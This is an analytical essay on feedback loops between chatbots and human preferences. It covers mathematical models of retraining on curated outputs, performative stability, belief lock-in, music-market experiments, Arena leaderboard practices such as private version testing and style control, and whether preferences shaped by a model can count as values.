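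How quickly people tire of a style would also matter. If they tire of it within weeks, ratings from experienced users could stop it from spreading, but raters who see each model only briefly might keep rewarding it. Whether exposure strengthens or weakens a preference therefore has to be tested for each feature, and none of these experiments shows which happens when people choose between outputs to provide training data for models.

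## Where a loop between models and preferences would end up

Even if researchers knew exactly how reading chatbot answers changes people's tastes, they would still have to work out what happens when a model and its users influence each other over many rounds of training. A small effect could fade away, or it could build up until every answer looks the same. Nobody has run such a loop with real people for long enough to find out, so most work on this question is mathematical, and its conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions about people.

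### If preferences never change

Take a model that can give only two answers, A and B, and that writes A with probability $p$. It writes two answers, a person picks one, and the developer trains the next model to match the picked answers. The two answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the person then picks A with probability $q$. A's share in the next round is

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)q = p + p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

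If $q$ is always 60% and A starts at 50%, A's share rises to 55%, then 60%, then 65%. After ten rounds it is 89%, and it keeps rising towards 100%. This is bias amplification, since nobody's taste has changed. The loop correctly favours the more popular answer, but A's share no longer reflects the 40% of choices that went the other way.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general version of this result. They had image generators in mind. Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each request, users enlarge their favourite, and many of the enlarged pictures have ended up in a public dataset. Ferbach and colleagues give each output a fixed reward $r$ and assume that users choose among $K$ outputs by an extended Bradley-Terry formula. Retraining only on the chosen outputs then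 raises the average of $e^r$ in every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(e^r)}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward available. The average therefore keeps rising as long as some outputs have higher rewards than others, and in the limit only the best-liked outputs remain.

When $K$ is very large, $t$ rounds of this process give the same model as RLHF with a penalty of strength $1/t$ for moving away from the starting model. Each extra round works like weakening that penalty.

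Even if people's preferences stay fixed, the loop leads only to their favourite among the outputs that the first model could already produce.

Developers seldom train only on selected outputs. Suppose half the training data in each round comes from an outside source in which A and B are equally common. A's share would then settle near 55% instead of rising to 100%. If only 20% of the outside answers were A, A's share would settle at about 24%, even though people still chose A over B 60% of the time.

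### If preferences follow the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' tastes change too. They describe each output $x$ by a list of numbers $\varphi(x)$, which might stand for its tone or topic, and describe users' taste in round $t$ by a similar list, $w_t$. The reward $r_t(x)$ measures how well the two match, from −1 to 1. A user who sees $K$ outputs picks $x_k$ with probability

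$$\frac{e^{\tau r_t(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\tau r_t(x_j)}}$$

With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. The developer then retrains the model on a mixture of selected outputs and outside "reference" data:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\, p_t(x) H_t(x)$$

Here $p_t(x)$ is the share of the model's outputs that are $x$, and $H_t(x)$ is the factor by which users' choices raise or lower that share. In the first round of the two-answer example, $H$ is 1.1 for A, which takes it from 50% to 55%. Finally, users' taste moves towards the average features $\bar\varphi$ of the new model's outputs:

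$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main image experiments |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ | How many outputs a user chooses among | Treated as infinite |
| $\tau$ | How sharply users choose (at 0, they would pick at random) | 5 |
| $\eta$ | Share of training data that comes from selected outputs | 1 or 0.1 |
| $\beta$ | How far taste moves towards the model's output in each round (not the RLHF penalty, which often has the same symbol) | 0.01 |

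If the developer trains only on selected outputs ($\eta = 1$), the loop has many possible end states. Every output $x_i$ has one, in which

$$p^*(x_i) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad w^* = \varphi(x_i)$$

The loop ends with the model producing only $x_i$ and users' preferences matching it exactly. Because preferences shift with what the model produces, $x_i$ can be any output, even one that few people liked at first, whereas with fixed preferences it could only be one of the best-liked outputs.

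Enough reference data changes this. If

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1$$

there is exactly one end state, and the loop reaches it from any start. $L_p$ and $L_w$ measure how sensitive retraining is to changes in the model and in users' taste, and both grow quickly with $\tau$.

The two-answer example shows how a loop can have more than one end state. Suppose people have no view of their own and choose A exactly as often as the model currently writes it, so that $q = p$. A's share in the next round is then $3p^2 - 2p^3$. A model at exactly 50% stays there, but any small departure initially grows by about half each round.

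| A's share after | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 60% preference, selected answers only | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 74% | 89% |
| Fixed 60% preference, half reference data | 50% | 53% | 54% | 54% | 55% | 55% |
| Preference follows model, start at 51% | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% | 58% | 92% |
| Preference follows model, start at 49% | 49% | 49% | 48% | 47% | 42% | 8% |

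Two populations that started out indifferent end up with nearly opposite preferences because their first models differed by two percentage points, an example of path dependence. After ten rounds, each developer could survey its users and find that they overwhelmingly like what its model does.

If half the training data comes from a 50/50 reference, the loop returns to 50% from either starting point. If only a tenth does, the loop still ends at either 94% or 6%. In this example, the two end states merge into one only when reference data makes up at least a third of the training data.

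### Experiments with simulated users

Wei and colleagues tested their equations by repeatedly retraining real image and text generators, but they used formulas, not human participants, to simulate users' choices and changes in taste.

In the main experiment, a generator trained on ten kinds of pictures made 10,000 images per round. The researchers selected 5,000 by the choice rule, retrained the generator and repeated this for 20 rounds. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% reference data, all ten kinds stayed near 10% in both runs. Similarly, when GPT-2 was trained only on selected news articles it had generated and the simulated users preferred sport, the share of sports stories passed 90% within ten rounds.

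These results are much weaker evidence of path dependence than they seem. The aeroplane run and the cat run started from the same model and differed only in what users wanted at the start. In each run, the model ended up producing what its users had preferred all along, which is what Ferbach and colleagues' theory predicts for fixed preferences. To show that a loop can create preferences, the researchers would have needed to pair users who had the same taste with models that started out different.

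The simulated users' taste also hardly changed. At an adaptation rate of 0.01, their original taste still had 82% of the weight after 20 rounds. When the researchers raised the rate to 0.3, aeroplanes came to dominate the model's pictures more slowly, because the users were at first learning to like the varied pictures the model was still making.

The users were also unrealistically decisive. With $\tau$ at 5, someone who wants aeroplanes picks one over another kind of picture about 99% of the time. With $\tau$ at 1, the figure is about 73%, which is still a stronger preference than most in real rating data. At that setting, the mix of pictures stayed close to balanced. The equations predict that aeroplanes would take over eventually even then, so either 20 rounds were too few or real training doesn't follow the equations closely.

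The theorems cover only extreme cases. The guarantee of a single end state is very conservative. At $\tau = 5$ it applies only if fewer than about one in ten billion training examples come from selected outputs, whereas the experiments used one in ten. The lock-in theorem requires a large initial advantage. If the outputs have no features in common, the model must already produce the eventual winner more than 87.5% of the time, and users' taste must already be close to it. The two-answer example suggests that much smaller advantages can cause lock-in, but it assumes that people adapt completely.

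### Why a stable loop can serve people badly

Suppose a developer releases a model, collects new data from people who have used it, retrains, and gets the same model back. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues called such a model performatively stable in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, write the condition as

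$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta^*)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for a model, $\mathcal{D}(\theta^*)$ is the data people produce once model $\theta^*$ is in use, and $\ell$ is the model's error on a piece of data $z$. A stable model is the best fit to the data that it helped to create.

The 2020 paper proved that retraining leads to one stable model if the error function is well behaved and small changes to the model change the data only slightly. Otherwise retraining may never settle, and a stable model may not exist. This can happen when people act on a cut-off, as when doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a certain level. Farina and Perdomo show that for convex error functions, a developer can always find a stable mixture of models to choose from at random, however strongly the models influence people. Since stability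 can be achieved whatever the models do to people, it is a weak reason to favor them.

In the two-answer example, a model that always writes A is stable, and so is one that always writes B. Even if A solves the user's problem 90% of the time and B only 60%, a loop that has settled on B stays there, because users have come to expect B and the model never writes A for them to compare. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) distinguishes stable models from performatively optimal ones, which have the lowest error once their effect on the data is taken into account. Even a performatively optimal model may only be good at predicting what people will choose, which a developer could achieve by making people more predictable.

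Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, cite this research as related work and study something similar in language models. They repeated the RLHF process four times, each time collecting new preference pairs from the latest model. A large, fixed reward model stood in for the human raters, and a smaller reward model learned from its choices. The researchers could therefore always check whether the language model was improving by the large model's standard or just exploiting the smaller model's mistakes.

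The mistakes became less harmful with each round, especially when the researchers kept all earlier preference pairs. This supports the view that loops find existing preferences, since repeated rating brought the model closer to a fixed standard. But for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four. When the researchers continued from the latest language model instead of restarting from the original, the model often failed to recover from early mistakes. A loop can apparently stop improving before it reaches what raters want, even when their preferences never change. The study can't show what would happen if those preferences did change, because its stand-in for the raters was fixed.

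### Beliefs that people hand back to each other

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, apply similar reasoning to beliefs. In their mathematical model, $N-1$ people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements of their own and also listens to the AI, which learns its estimate from all the people. But everyone treats the AI as an independent source, so people count their own opinions again when the AI repeats them. If the AI gives each person's view a weight of $\lambda_1$ and each person gives the AI's view a weight of $\lambda_2$, the group becomes confident in a wrong answer whenever

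$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

Below this threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 people and an AI, the group gets stuck if both weights are above 0.1.

Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to put less trust in each source as a group grows, so this result is less alarming for a chatbot with millions of users than it sounds. If the AI averaged its users' views, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$, and the group would get stuck only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The model also concerns questions with a correct answer, so, like the experiment with faces, it may not apply to tastes such as a liking for bullet points.

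The researchers also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinion and announced a summary, and the simulated people updated their opinions according to how much the researchers had told them to trust it. On one topic, the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps and were almost identical after 200 rounds. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the convergence is unsurprising because the models were told to trust a summary of each other's views and received no new information.

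The most interesting evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of concepts in users' own messages dropped suddenly after new GPT versions were released and stayed lower. They call this the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs. The drop is consistent with such a loop, but a new version may also attract different users or encourage existing ones to use it for different tasks, and people can write about fewer things without changing what they believe. In some cases variety increased over time, and the researchers suggest this may be because people learned to use the models for more purposes.

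### How much depends on the assumptions

Wei and colleagues' equation for taste contains no permanent part. Whatever people valued at first loses weight in every round, and $\beta$ determines only how quickly. If people instead keep some taste of their own, the loop may return to it. Hardt shows this for models that predict a score for each item, such as how long people will watch a video. Write the new prediction as

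$$f_{t+1} = s + c f_t$$

where $s$ is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model and $c$ is the model's influence. If $c$ is between 0 and 1, the prediction settles at $s/(1-c)$ from any start. With $c$ at 0.9, 12% of the initial error is left after 20 rounds. Stronger influence needs a correction that stops predictions from growing, but the original ranking of the items can still survive.

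This is probably the best theoretical argument that loops reveal values people already hold, but it has two gaps. One is that the loop is only guaranteed to preserve the ranking if the model influences all items about equally. An item with $s = 0.3$ and $c = 0.5$ settles at 0.6, while one with $s = 0.2$ and $c = 0.8$ settles at 1.0 and overtakes it. Experiments on people's tastes suggest that exposure affects some features more than others.

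The other gap is that selecting outputs is different from predicting scores. Suppose people would choose A 60% of the time if left alone, but a share $k$ of their preference follows the model:

$$q = (1-k) \times 60\% + k p$$

If $k$ is one-sixth or less, A always wins in the end. If $k$ is one-half, A wins only when the first model writes it more than 40% of the time. If the first model writes A less often than that, B wins completely, and people end up choosing A only 30% of the time. So a lasting preference for A is enough for A to win only if the model's influence is weak enough or the first model was reasonably close to what people wanted.

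Nobody appears to have measured this influence for chatbot users, or the adaptation rate in Wei and colleagues' equation. The rate is defined per round of training, so it is hard to guess. At a rate of 0.01, people's original taste loses half its weight after 69 rounds, or about 17 years if a developer retrains four times a year. At a rate of 0.3, it loses half its weight after two rounds.

Taste may move away from the average output rather than towards it. People got tired of the warm models in the month-long trial, and readers turned against "delve". If people chose A less often the more the model wrote it, with $q = 1-p$, a loop starting at either 51% or 49% would return to 50%. Wei and colleagues discuss more complicated responses, but in all of them taste still moves towards what the model produces.

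They also assume a single platform. If half of all chatbots leaned towards A and half towards B, people who used both kinds equally would see a balanced mixture, and nothing would push their taste either way. In the two-answer example, models at 51% and 49% with the same users would both stay where they were, but the slightest imbalance between them would eventually tip both in the same direction. Competition therefore helps only while the competitors stay different, and developers who copy the market leader or train on each other's outputs behave more like one platform. The tastes of separate user groups could instead diverge, so parallel loops would make a useful test.

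With enough reference data, the end state doesn't depend on the starting point, but it may still have little to do with what people value. In Hardt's analysis, language models that train on a mixture of real text and their own unselected outputs converge to the source of the real text, whatever anyone prefers. Wei and colleagues propose choosing reference data to steer the result. In one experiment, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the pictures, so they used reference data that consisted almost entirely of those four. This worked even though the simulated users had started out wanting aeroplanes. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the same method to filter content out.

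If a developer's models always end up in the same place, however they start, this may only reflect what was in the reference data, so it doesn't show that the developer has found what the public wants. The reference data isn't fully outside the loop if people wrote some of it with a chatbot's help.

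## Whether model rankings reinforce themselves

Nobody can rerun the history of chatbots from a different starting point, but researchers at Columbia University have done something similar with songs. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Most of these people came from a site for teenagers. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

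The researchers randomly assigned the visitors who saw download counts to one of eight "worlds". Every world had the same songs and started with no downloads, and visitors saw only the counts from their own world. If a song did well in one world and badly in another, the difference had to come from luck and visitors' influence on one another.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than they were among visitors who chose independently. The hits also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects grew when the researchers listed songs in order of popularity instead of in a random grid. Quality still mattered, if quality means a song's share of downloads among independent visitors. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere.

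Salganik and colleagues point out that the more people know about each other's choices, the more they seem to agree, which makes a hit look predictable in hindsight. The other worlds in their experiment show that visitors might have picked a different song, but someone who saw only one world could easily conclude that its visitors had liked the winner best. Chatbot users have only one world, so there is no other to show whether they might have favored a different model.

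In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity ranking in a music market with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so the inverted ranking didn't hold for the market as a whole. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes a theoretical mechanism that may explain this recovery. Some people ignore popularity and choose the better option, which gives others a reason to choose it too, until it takes the lead.

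These experiments are good evidence that a ranking can sustain itself, at least when the options are close in quality. They don't show that anyone's taste changed, because visitors may have tried the popular songs first.

### What blind voting prevents

Arena's votes are blind, so a model's rank can't sway voters the way a download count can. In this respect, the voters are like the visitors who chose songs independently.

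The protection isn't perfect. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which attackers could accurately tell which model had written an answer. Ordinary voters who don't mean to cheat may also sometimes recognise a familiar style.

A recent change has also brought some less independent votes into the rankings. Since March 2026, Arena has converted 10% of its direct chats, in which a person talks to a single model, into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these votes favoured models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. We would expect this if people come to prefer a style they are used to. But they may have chosen to chat with that company's model because they already liked its style, or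 a model from the same company may continue the conversation more smoothly. When Arena began counting these votes in May 2026, it added a term to its Bradley-Terry formula to remove the advantage from the scores.

Developers can also change their models to suit Arena's voters, whereas the bands couldn't rewrite their songs after seeing the download counts. A ranking could therefore reinforce itself through these changes, even if every vote were independent.

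### Choosing which version to submit

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The Arena score Meta advertised belonged to a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Arena said in a statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked far lower.

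Meta had clearly built a model to please raters, and Arena's voters liked it, but that doesn't mean the voters' tastes had changed. People who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one Arena ranked, so the ranked version probably had little chance to shape what people wanted.

Meta had also tried many other versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is an audit of Arena by researchers, most of them at Cohere, a company that submits its own models to the site. They found 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena in March 2025, and ten from Google between January and March. A developer could compare the scores of all its versions and publish only the best one.

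To see how much this could help, write the measured score of version $k$ as

$$m_k = q_k + \epsilon_k$$

where $q_k$ is how much Arena's voters as a group really like the version and $\epsilon_k$ is luck in the votes. A developer who picks the highest $m_k$ tends to pick a version that voters like, but also one that was lucky.

Arena replied to the audit that luck adds only about 11 points if a developer tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. On its scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of the time. The 11-point estimate seems right. An early 2025 table on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists a margin of error of 5 or 6 points for a model with 9,871 votes. That implies a standard error of about 5 points with 3,000 votes. The luckiest of 50 equally good versions would on average score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or roughly 11 points. New votes would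 gradually remove this advantage.

The audit's own estimates are much higher but inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. Both come from a simulation, and Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the versions' scores arbitrarily.

The researchers ran a more informative test on the real site by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the difference was probably due to chance, as Arena says. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Their margins of error overlap slightly, but at least part of this gap is probably real.

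Real differences between versions of a model matter more for a feedback loop than luck. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best models, which is reasonable if its voters want what other people want. But if its voters have unusual tastes, private testing helps developers find the version that best suits those tastes, and new votes from similar people will confirm the choice.

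Arena's April 2026 rules address the luck but not this problem. A model tested before release has a preliminary score until it collects enough new votes, and a developer that gives the public early access on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Developers can still test several versions, withdraw them and receive the results privately. The audit had recommended limiting developers to perhaps three versions at a time and publishing every score. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first public response did not mention the hidden scores, because those scores would show outsiders how well each company was really doing.

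### More data for the leaders

A high rank could also help a developer build its next model. Companies that run models on Arena can see the prompts those models answer. The audit estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all prompts and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. Another 41 models, whose developers share more than the finished model, had received 8.9%.

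Arena countered that open models' true share was 40.9% and that the audit had left out models like Llama. But the audit's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides mostly disagree about which models count as open.

Part of this imbalance came from rank itself. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, a public model was more likely to appear in a battle if its score was higher or more uncertain, so leading models collected more prompts. By April 2026, Arena had changed the rule so that public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, although new and leading models can still appear more often. Appearing more often doesn't directly raise a model's score, because Arena reweights the votes to correct for it. Any benefit to its score would have to come from what developers do with the data.

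Developers that submit more models also collect more data. When Cohere had one private version on the site, it collected 5.9% of prompts, and with three it collected 19.4%. A model stops collecting data once Arena retires it. The audit found that Arena had quietly retired 205 of 243 public models, including about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. Arena now publishes a list of retired models.

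No model seems to hold first place for long. In November 2024, an experimental Gemini model from Google took the lead on the 14th, a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o overtook it on the 20th, and another Gemini model retook the lead on the 21st. If being ranked first strongly helped a model stay there, the lead would probably change less often. But the same two companies were trading the lead, so a high rank may help companies more than individual models.

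### Does training on Arena data work?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment on how much a developer could gain from the data. The researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same number of examples, then used GPT-4o to compare the copies with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
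|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on the knowledge test fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned what works on Arena without improving in general. Arena objects that the experiment included no human votes, so it can't show what would happen on the actual leaderboard. ArenaHard usually ranks models in nearly the same order as Arena's voters, but this may not hold for a model trained on Arena's data.

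The knowledge test doesn't settle the question either, because we wouldn't expect a model to learn more facts by becoming more pleasant to talk to. To find out whether the copies had learned general preferences or only habits specific to Arena, the researchers would have had to show the copies' answers to people who don't use Arena.

Some of the gain could also come from repeated questions. Of the December 2024 prompts that Cohere received from Arena, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% if very similar prompts are counted. Someone with last month's prompts can therefore prepare a model for part of next month's test. This would raise the model's rank without providing evidence of what people value.

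Developers had access to useful Arena data, leaders got more of it, and training on it improved a model's performance on Arena-like prompts. These could form a loop. But nobody has measured how much of any company's rank comes from Arena data, and large companies can also learn from far more conversations with their own users.

### Taking style out of the score

If developers know that voters like long answers with plenty of formatting, they can climb the ranking by writing that way. In August 2024, the research group that ran the site at the time introduced a correction for this, called style control. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the method adds style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

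$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

The $z$ terms measure how much the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. For length, the method starts from

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

so a difference of 20 words counts for a lot between two short answers and for very little between two long ones. It then rescales each difference so that the features are comparable. The weights $\gamma$ show how strongly each feature affects votes, and the scores $s$ show how well the models do after allowing for style.

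Length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headings and bold text each had a weight of about 0.03 or less. If one unit is a typical difference in length between two answers, the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins about 56% of the time.

After the correction for style, Grok-2 mini fell from sixth place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from sixth to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to tenth. On difficult prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh. A ChatGPT model stayed first on both lists. Style therefore changed the order of models of similar quality but did not explain which model led. In the early 2025 table, though, xAI's Grok-3 preview tied for first place without the correction and came third with it.

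Style control makes padding less useful for climbing the ranking, which should weaken the loop for these four features. It doesn't adjust for flattery, tone or the order in which an answer makes its points. LMSYS also warns that length and quality can go together, since an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better. In that case, the correction removes some of the credit that voters had good reason to give.

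Neither the scores nor the weight on length can show where a preference came from. A change in the weight over the years might reflect changing tastes, but only if voters were judging the same kind of answers to the same kind of questions. Both have changed a great deal. According to the audit, English prompts fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025.

### Two votes out of 57,477

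Huang and colleagues found that removing two of 57,477 votes would change which model ranked first in an older set of Arena data. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking.

The top two models were both versions of GPT-4. The paper is inconsistent about which ranked first, but both of the removed votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. These upsets have a large effect because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, a vote changes a model's score in proportion to how surprising it is. A loss to a model it should beat 95% of the time counts for 0.95, while a loss to an equal counts for 0.5.

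| Ranking | Results removed to change first place | Total results | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

Arena's sensitivity to a few votes doesn't make its ranking arbitrary, as the basketball result shows. Basketball scores don't depend on what fans have learned to like, yet removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games was enough to change the top team, because the leaders were very close. Huang and colleagues also chose the most damaging votes to remove, and losing two random votes would almost never matter.

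MT-bench was much more stable. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully chosen questions. It also has only six models, so the gap between the best two may have been bigger. The researchers found no consistent difference in stability between rankings based on human votes and those based on AI judges.

A narrow lead could start a feedback loop. In the music markets, small differences in early downloads grew because later visitors could see them. If the model in first place gets more publicity, users and data than an equally good model in second, two unusual votes could have lasting effects. Otherwise, the two models will keep swapping places with little lasting effect.

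### Rankings from different voters

If Arena's ranking mostly reflected its enthusiasts' tastes, people outside Arena should rank the models differently. HUMAINE's paid British and American participants provide a partial test of this.

The two groups agreed on the best model of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It came first in HUMAINE and won a majority of votes against every rival in the LMArena data that Khalaf and colleagues analysed. So Arena's enthusiasts weren't the only people who preferred it, and its lead can't have come only from repeat prompts or luck in Arena's private tests.

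This is evidence that Arena's top rank is not purely a product of Arena, but much weaker evidence against a wider feedback loop. HUMAINE's participants may have picked up their tastes from the same popular chatbots as Arena's voters, and both groups compared models whose developers could already have learned from Arena's votes.

Agreement about first place is weak evidence of agreement about the rest of the list. HUMAINE's age groups ranked the models differently, so two groups of voters with different ages could easily disagree about the middle of the ranking without a feedback loop. The groups might also differ in the questions they ask or the length of their conversations.

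Comparisons also go out of date quickly. On 28 October 2026, a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led Arena's text ranking, which now applies style control by default. Google may have returned to the top because its high ranks brought it useful data, or because it builds good models. A more revealing test would compare models whose developers relied on Arena data to different degrees, and see which ones lost places when people outside Arena judged them. Developers would have to disclose what they trained on.

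## Whether a preference formed by a loop can count as a value

Suppose developers disclosed everything they trained on, and researchers used the records to show that years of chatbot use had taught people to prefer bullet points. A developer could accept this and reply that people do prefer bullet points now, so a model that writes them gives people what they want. More data about raters wouldn't show whether this is a good reply, because that depends on what makes a preference worth serving.

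### The argument from origins

The case against the developer has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have the preference because of the model.
2. A preference that a model produced can't vindicate that model.
3. So ratings that express the preference don't show that the model serves people's values.

The first premise is rarely true of a whole preference. In the original bullet-point example, earlier models caused only 20 of the 70 percentage points. People also disliked invented facts long before they used chatbots. "Because of" is ambiguous too. Nobody could prefer short chatbot answers to long ones before chatbots existed, but that preference may come from an older dislike of wasting time. The argument needs the stronger claim that people would have preferred something else if the model had been different. The month-long trial of warm and cold models came closest to showing this,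 and it found a difference of less than six points in people's interest in AI companionship.

The main objection is to the second premise. Every taste has causes, and education and art help create the tastes by which people judge them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people sometimes change their values on purpose, for example by practising an art form to appreciate it better. A student who finishes a music course may love string quartets that would once have bored her. She now judges the course with a taste that the course gave her, but it would be odd to conclude that she doesn't really value quartets.

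This objection shows that a preference can be worth having wherever it came from, but not that the student's approval is good evidence for the course, since she might have come to love whatever it taught. To judge it, we would also want to know whether she can now hear things she used to miss, and what musicians who trained elsewhere think of the course.

Bayes' rule shows how much the evidence weakens:

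$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{approval})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{approval})} = \frac{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to be good or bad for its users. If good models win their users' approval 95% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, approval raises the chance that the model is good from 50% to 83%. If people get so used to any model that bad ones win approval 80% of the time, approval raises that chance only to 54%. The second premise is therefore too strong. Approval can still be evidence that a model is good, but it is weaker evidence the more easily a bad model can produce it.

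### Two towns with different assistants

Two imaginary towns, Ashby and Barton, have residents who are alike in age, income, education and anything else that might affect their taste. At first, people in each town are evenly split between two styles of advice. Then Ashby gets an assistant that always opens with a recommendation, and Barton gets one that sets out the options and leaves the choice to the user. Three years later, researchers show everyone unlabelled answers in both styles, and 80% of people in each town choose the style of their own assistant.

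A developer who surveyed only Ashby would conclude that people want recommendations. The ratings accurately reflect what Ashby's residents want today, and most of them would be annoyed if somebody swapped their assistant for Barton's. But the ratings give a third town no reason to choose Ashby's assistant over Barton's, because people there would probably end up happy with either.

Preferences that the towns share are more informative. If 95% of people in both towns reject answers with invented facts, the difference between the assistants can't explain their agreement, though something the assistants have in common still could.

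The result could also be uneven. Suppose 90% of people in Ashby choose recommendations, and 40% of people in Barton do. In the earlier formula for a person's choice, let $X$ be 1 in Ashby and −1 in Barton, and ignore differences between individuals:

$$b + e = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.20, \qquad b - e = \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx -0.41$$

This makes $b$ about 0.90, so roughly 71% of people would have chosen recommendations without either assistant's influence. Ashby's ratings would then reflect a preference that people already had and that the assistant strengthened. But the calculation assumes that both assistants changed people's tastes equally. If Ashby's assistant had more than five times as much influence as the other, residents could have been evenly split at the start.

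Suppose everyone learns about the experiment. Some people in Ashby say they are just used to recommendations and wouldn't mind changing. Others still want them, because they make fewer mistakes on their tax forms when the assistant tells them what to do. Someone in Barton could check this reason and might accept it.

A developer would be high-handed to override a taste that people understand and still endorse. But the endorsement of people in Ashby is weak evidence that they have the better assistant if people in Barton endorse their own taste just as readily. The assistants may also have shaped the values behind the endorsement. For example, people whose assistant always leaves the choice to them may come to care more about deciding for themselves.

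*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses two tests for when steering people's choices is legitimate. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein propose that the people steered should judge themselves better off afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objects that manipulation could produce that judgement too, and proposes that people should consider the influence beneficial both before and after it happens.

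Both assistants pass the first test. They may also pass Pettigrew's if the initial even split came from people who didn't care either way. His test protects people who already had a firm view, but it does little for people with constructed preferences, who work out what they want only when someone asks.

People in Ashby can therefore really value recommendations, but this isn't a population value, because the same people would have preferred the opposite if they had lived in Barton.

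### Sour grapes

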